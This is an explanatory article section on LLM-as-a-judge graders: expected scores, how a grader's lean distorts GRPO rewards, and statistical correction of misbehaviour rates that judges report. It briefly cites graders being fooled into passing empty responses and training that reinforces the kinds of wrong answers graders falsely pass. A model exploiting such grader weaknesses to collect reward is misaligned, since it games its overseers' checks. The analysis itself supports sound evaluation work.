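A grader might give one response a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 5, and another a 60% probability of scoring 4 and a 40% probability of scoring 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only one score as a main reason a judge's scores can conflict with its direct comparisons of responses.

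*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the expected score on pairs of responses with a known human preference. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without reasoning, using the expected score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. The most likely scores were equal for 35% of the pairs, and the expected score picked the better response in 69% of those.

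Using expected scores helps less when the grader reasons first, because it then puts nearly all its probability on one score. With reasoning, Llama's accuracy using expected scores was 72.7%. The method also requires token probabilities, and *Auditing the Judge* notes that one commercial interface reveals only the 20 most likely tokens. That is enough for a five-point scale but can leave out many scores on a 100-point scale.

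Averaging doesn't remove a preference for a number, either. Suppose an unbiased grader would split its probability evenly between 3 and 4 for one response and between 4 and 5 for another, so the expected scores are 3.5 and 4.5. A preference that doubles the weight of 4 changes them to 3.67 and 4.33. The order is still right, but the difference shrinks by a third.

### What a lean does to training

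Developers often turn a grader's marks into rewards. GRPO, described earlier, compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so a grader that adds 0.5 to every score doesn't affect training. Scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 have the same effect as 2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5. But if the highest possible score is 5, a grader that adds a full point gives the same reward to answers that deserve 4 and answers that deserve 5.

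Many graders give only a pass or a fail, worth a reward of 1 or 0. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some of these graders passed responses with no content, and that retraining reduced the problem.

Unlike a constant added to every score, a grader's lean towards "pass" doesn't cancel out when answers are compared. Suppose a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong answers pass. The expected reward is then t for a right answer and f for a wrong one, so the gap training can learn from is t − f.

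Suppose a grader samples its verdict, and the evidence for "pass" is +2 in log-odds for every right answer and −2 for every wrong one. The table shows the effect of adding three different prior biases to that evidence. The last column covers groups of eight answers, four of them right.

| Lean towards "pass" | Right answers passed (%) | Wrong answers passed (%) | Reward gap | Groups in which all eight pass (%) |
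|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| +2 | 98 | 50 | 0.48 | 6 |
| +4 | 99.8 | 88 | 0.12 | 60 |

A group provides no training signal when all eight of its answers pass. With a lean of +4, this happens in 60% of the developer's groups, and the rewards in the others only weakly indicate which answers are right. A lean towards "fail" shrinks the gap by the same amount and produces groups in which every answer fails.

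GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes up for part of the loss. In large groups with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a lean of +4 reduces the raw gap to 15% of its original size, but the standardised gap only to 32%.

The errors in this example are random, but if a grader passes one kind of wrong answer more often than others, training will encourage that kind. Pan and colleagues explain that the reward often arrives only at the end of a response, so a false pass also encourages all the steps that led to the wrong answer.

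A developer who can read the grader's probabilities could use the log-odds of "pass" as the reward. A constant bias toward either verdict would then cancel when rewards are compared, because log-odds of 6 and 2 differ by the same amount as 2 and −2. But a few extreme values could dominate training, especially if the grader reasons first and ends up almost certain.

### What a lean does to reported rates

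Developers also use graders to estimate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the grader detects 90% of those cases but also flags 5% of the harmless transcripts. It flags 90 of the 100 misbehaving transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 5.85%, almost six times the true rate.

In this situation, the reported rate depends more on the grader's bias than on the model's behaviour. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the reported rate would rise to 6.7%. If the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6% with no change in behaviour, the reported rate would rise to 6.8%. A small change in the grader's yes/no preference or suspicion threshold could easily cause that increase in false alarms.

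The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, recovers the true rate. If d is the detection rate, a the false alarm rate and θ the true rate, then

reported rate = d × θ + a × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate − a) / (d − a)

In the example, this is (0.0585 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.0085/0.85 = 1%. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the same kind of quantity as the reward gap t − f. When the denominator is zero, the grader flags good and bad transcripts equally often, so the correction is impossible.

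In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to language-model judges. They estimate d and a from human-labelled items and give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both. In a test on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

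The labelled items don't need the same share of bad cases as the stream, because the correction uses only the error rates within each class. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by varying the share in the labelled set while the true rate stayed near 51%. The correction's average error stayed below 0.7 points. The paper's own method was off by 14 points when the labelled set's share was 30% or 70%, but it used labels more efficiently when the shares matched.

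### How many labels the correction needs

When misbehaviour is rare, the correction is very sensitive to errors in a. If the developer measures the false alarm rate as 6% when it is really 5%, the corrected rate in the example is −0.2%. Such impossible results occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to estimate how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three labels were available to estimate one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

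With 500 labelled harmless transcripts, the corrected estimate of 1% would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points under the variance formula of Lee and colleagues. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 10,000 such transcripts. But people could label 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts and count the bad ones directly, which would give a margin of only 0.2 points without the grader.

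Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. The judge needs low error rates, and it has the best chance when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. When the true rate of misbehaviour is 1%, a grader with a 5% false alarm rate is far from meeting the condition. With 0.1% false alarms and 90% detection, the corrected estimate's margin of error would be about half as wide as the one from human labels alone.

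### When error rates differ between models

A grader's error rates can differ between models, so correcting two models' results with rates measured on only one of them can distort the comparison. Suppose models A and B both misbehave 1% of the time, but the grader's false alarm rate is 5% for A and 8% for B, perhaps because B writes in a more suspicious style. The reported rates are 5.85% and 8.82%. Correcting both with the error rates for A gives 1% for A and 4.5% for B, so B seems to misbehave more than four times as often. The correction also widens the gap slightly, because it divides the gap by the grader's J, which is 0.85 here. With a weaker grader whose J is 0.2, it would multiply the gap by five.

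Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind (confidence interval 19.4 to 49.3 points). The corrected result was further from the truth than the raw one, yet it looked statistically secure. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

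Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the average of the human labels for each model and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times too large.

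Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference rules out using shared error rates, but a small one doesn't guarantee that using them is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were almost equal and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, yet the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

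Checking this requires labels for every model or source in the comparison, which developers don't always have. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often comments from different reviewers were similar, across 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of two human reviewers, so the paper had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for them, which it calls plausible but untested. The false alarm rate was estimated from three errors in 94 labelled pairs, so the true rate could be between about 1% and 9%.
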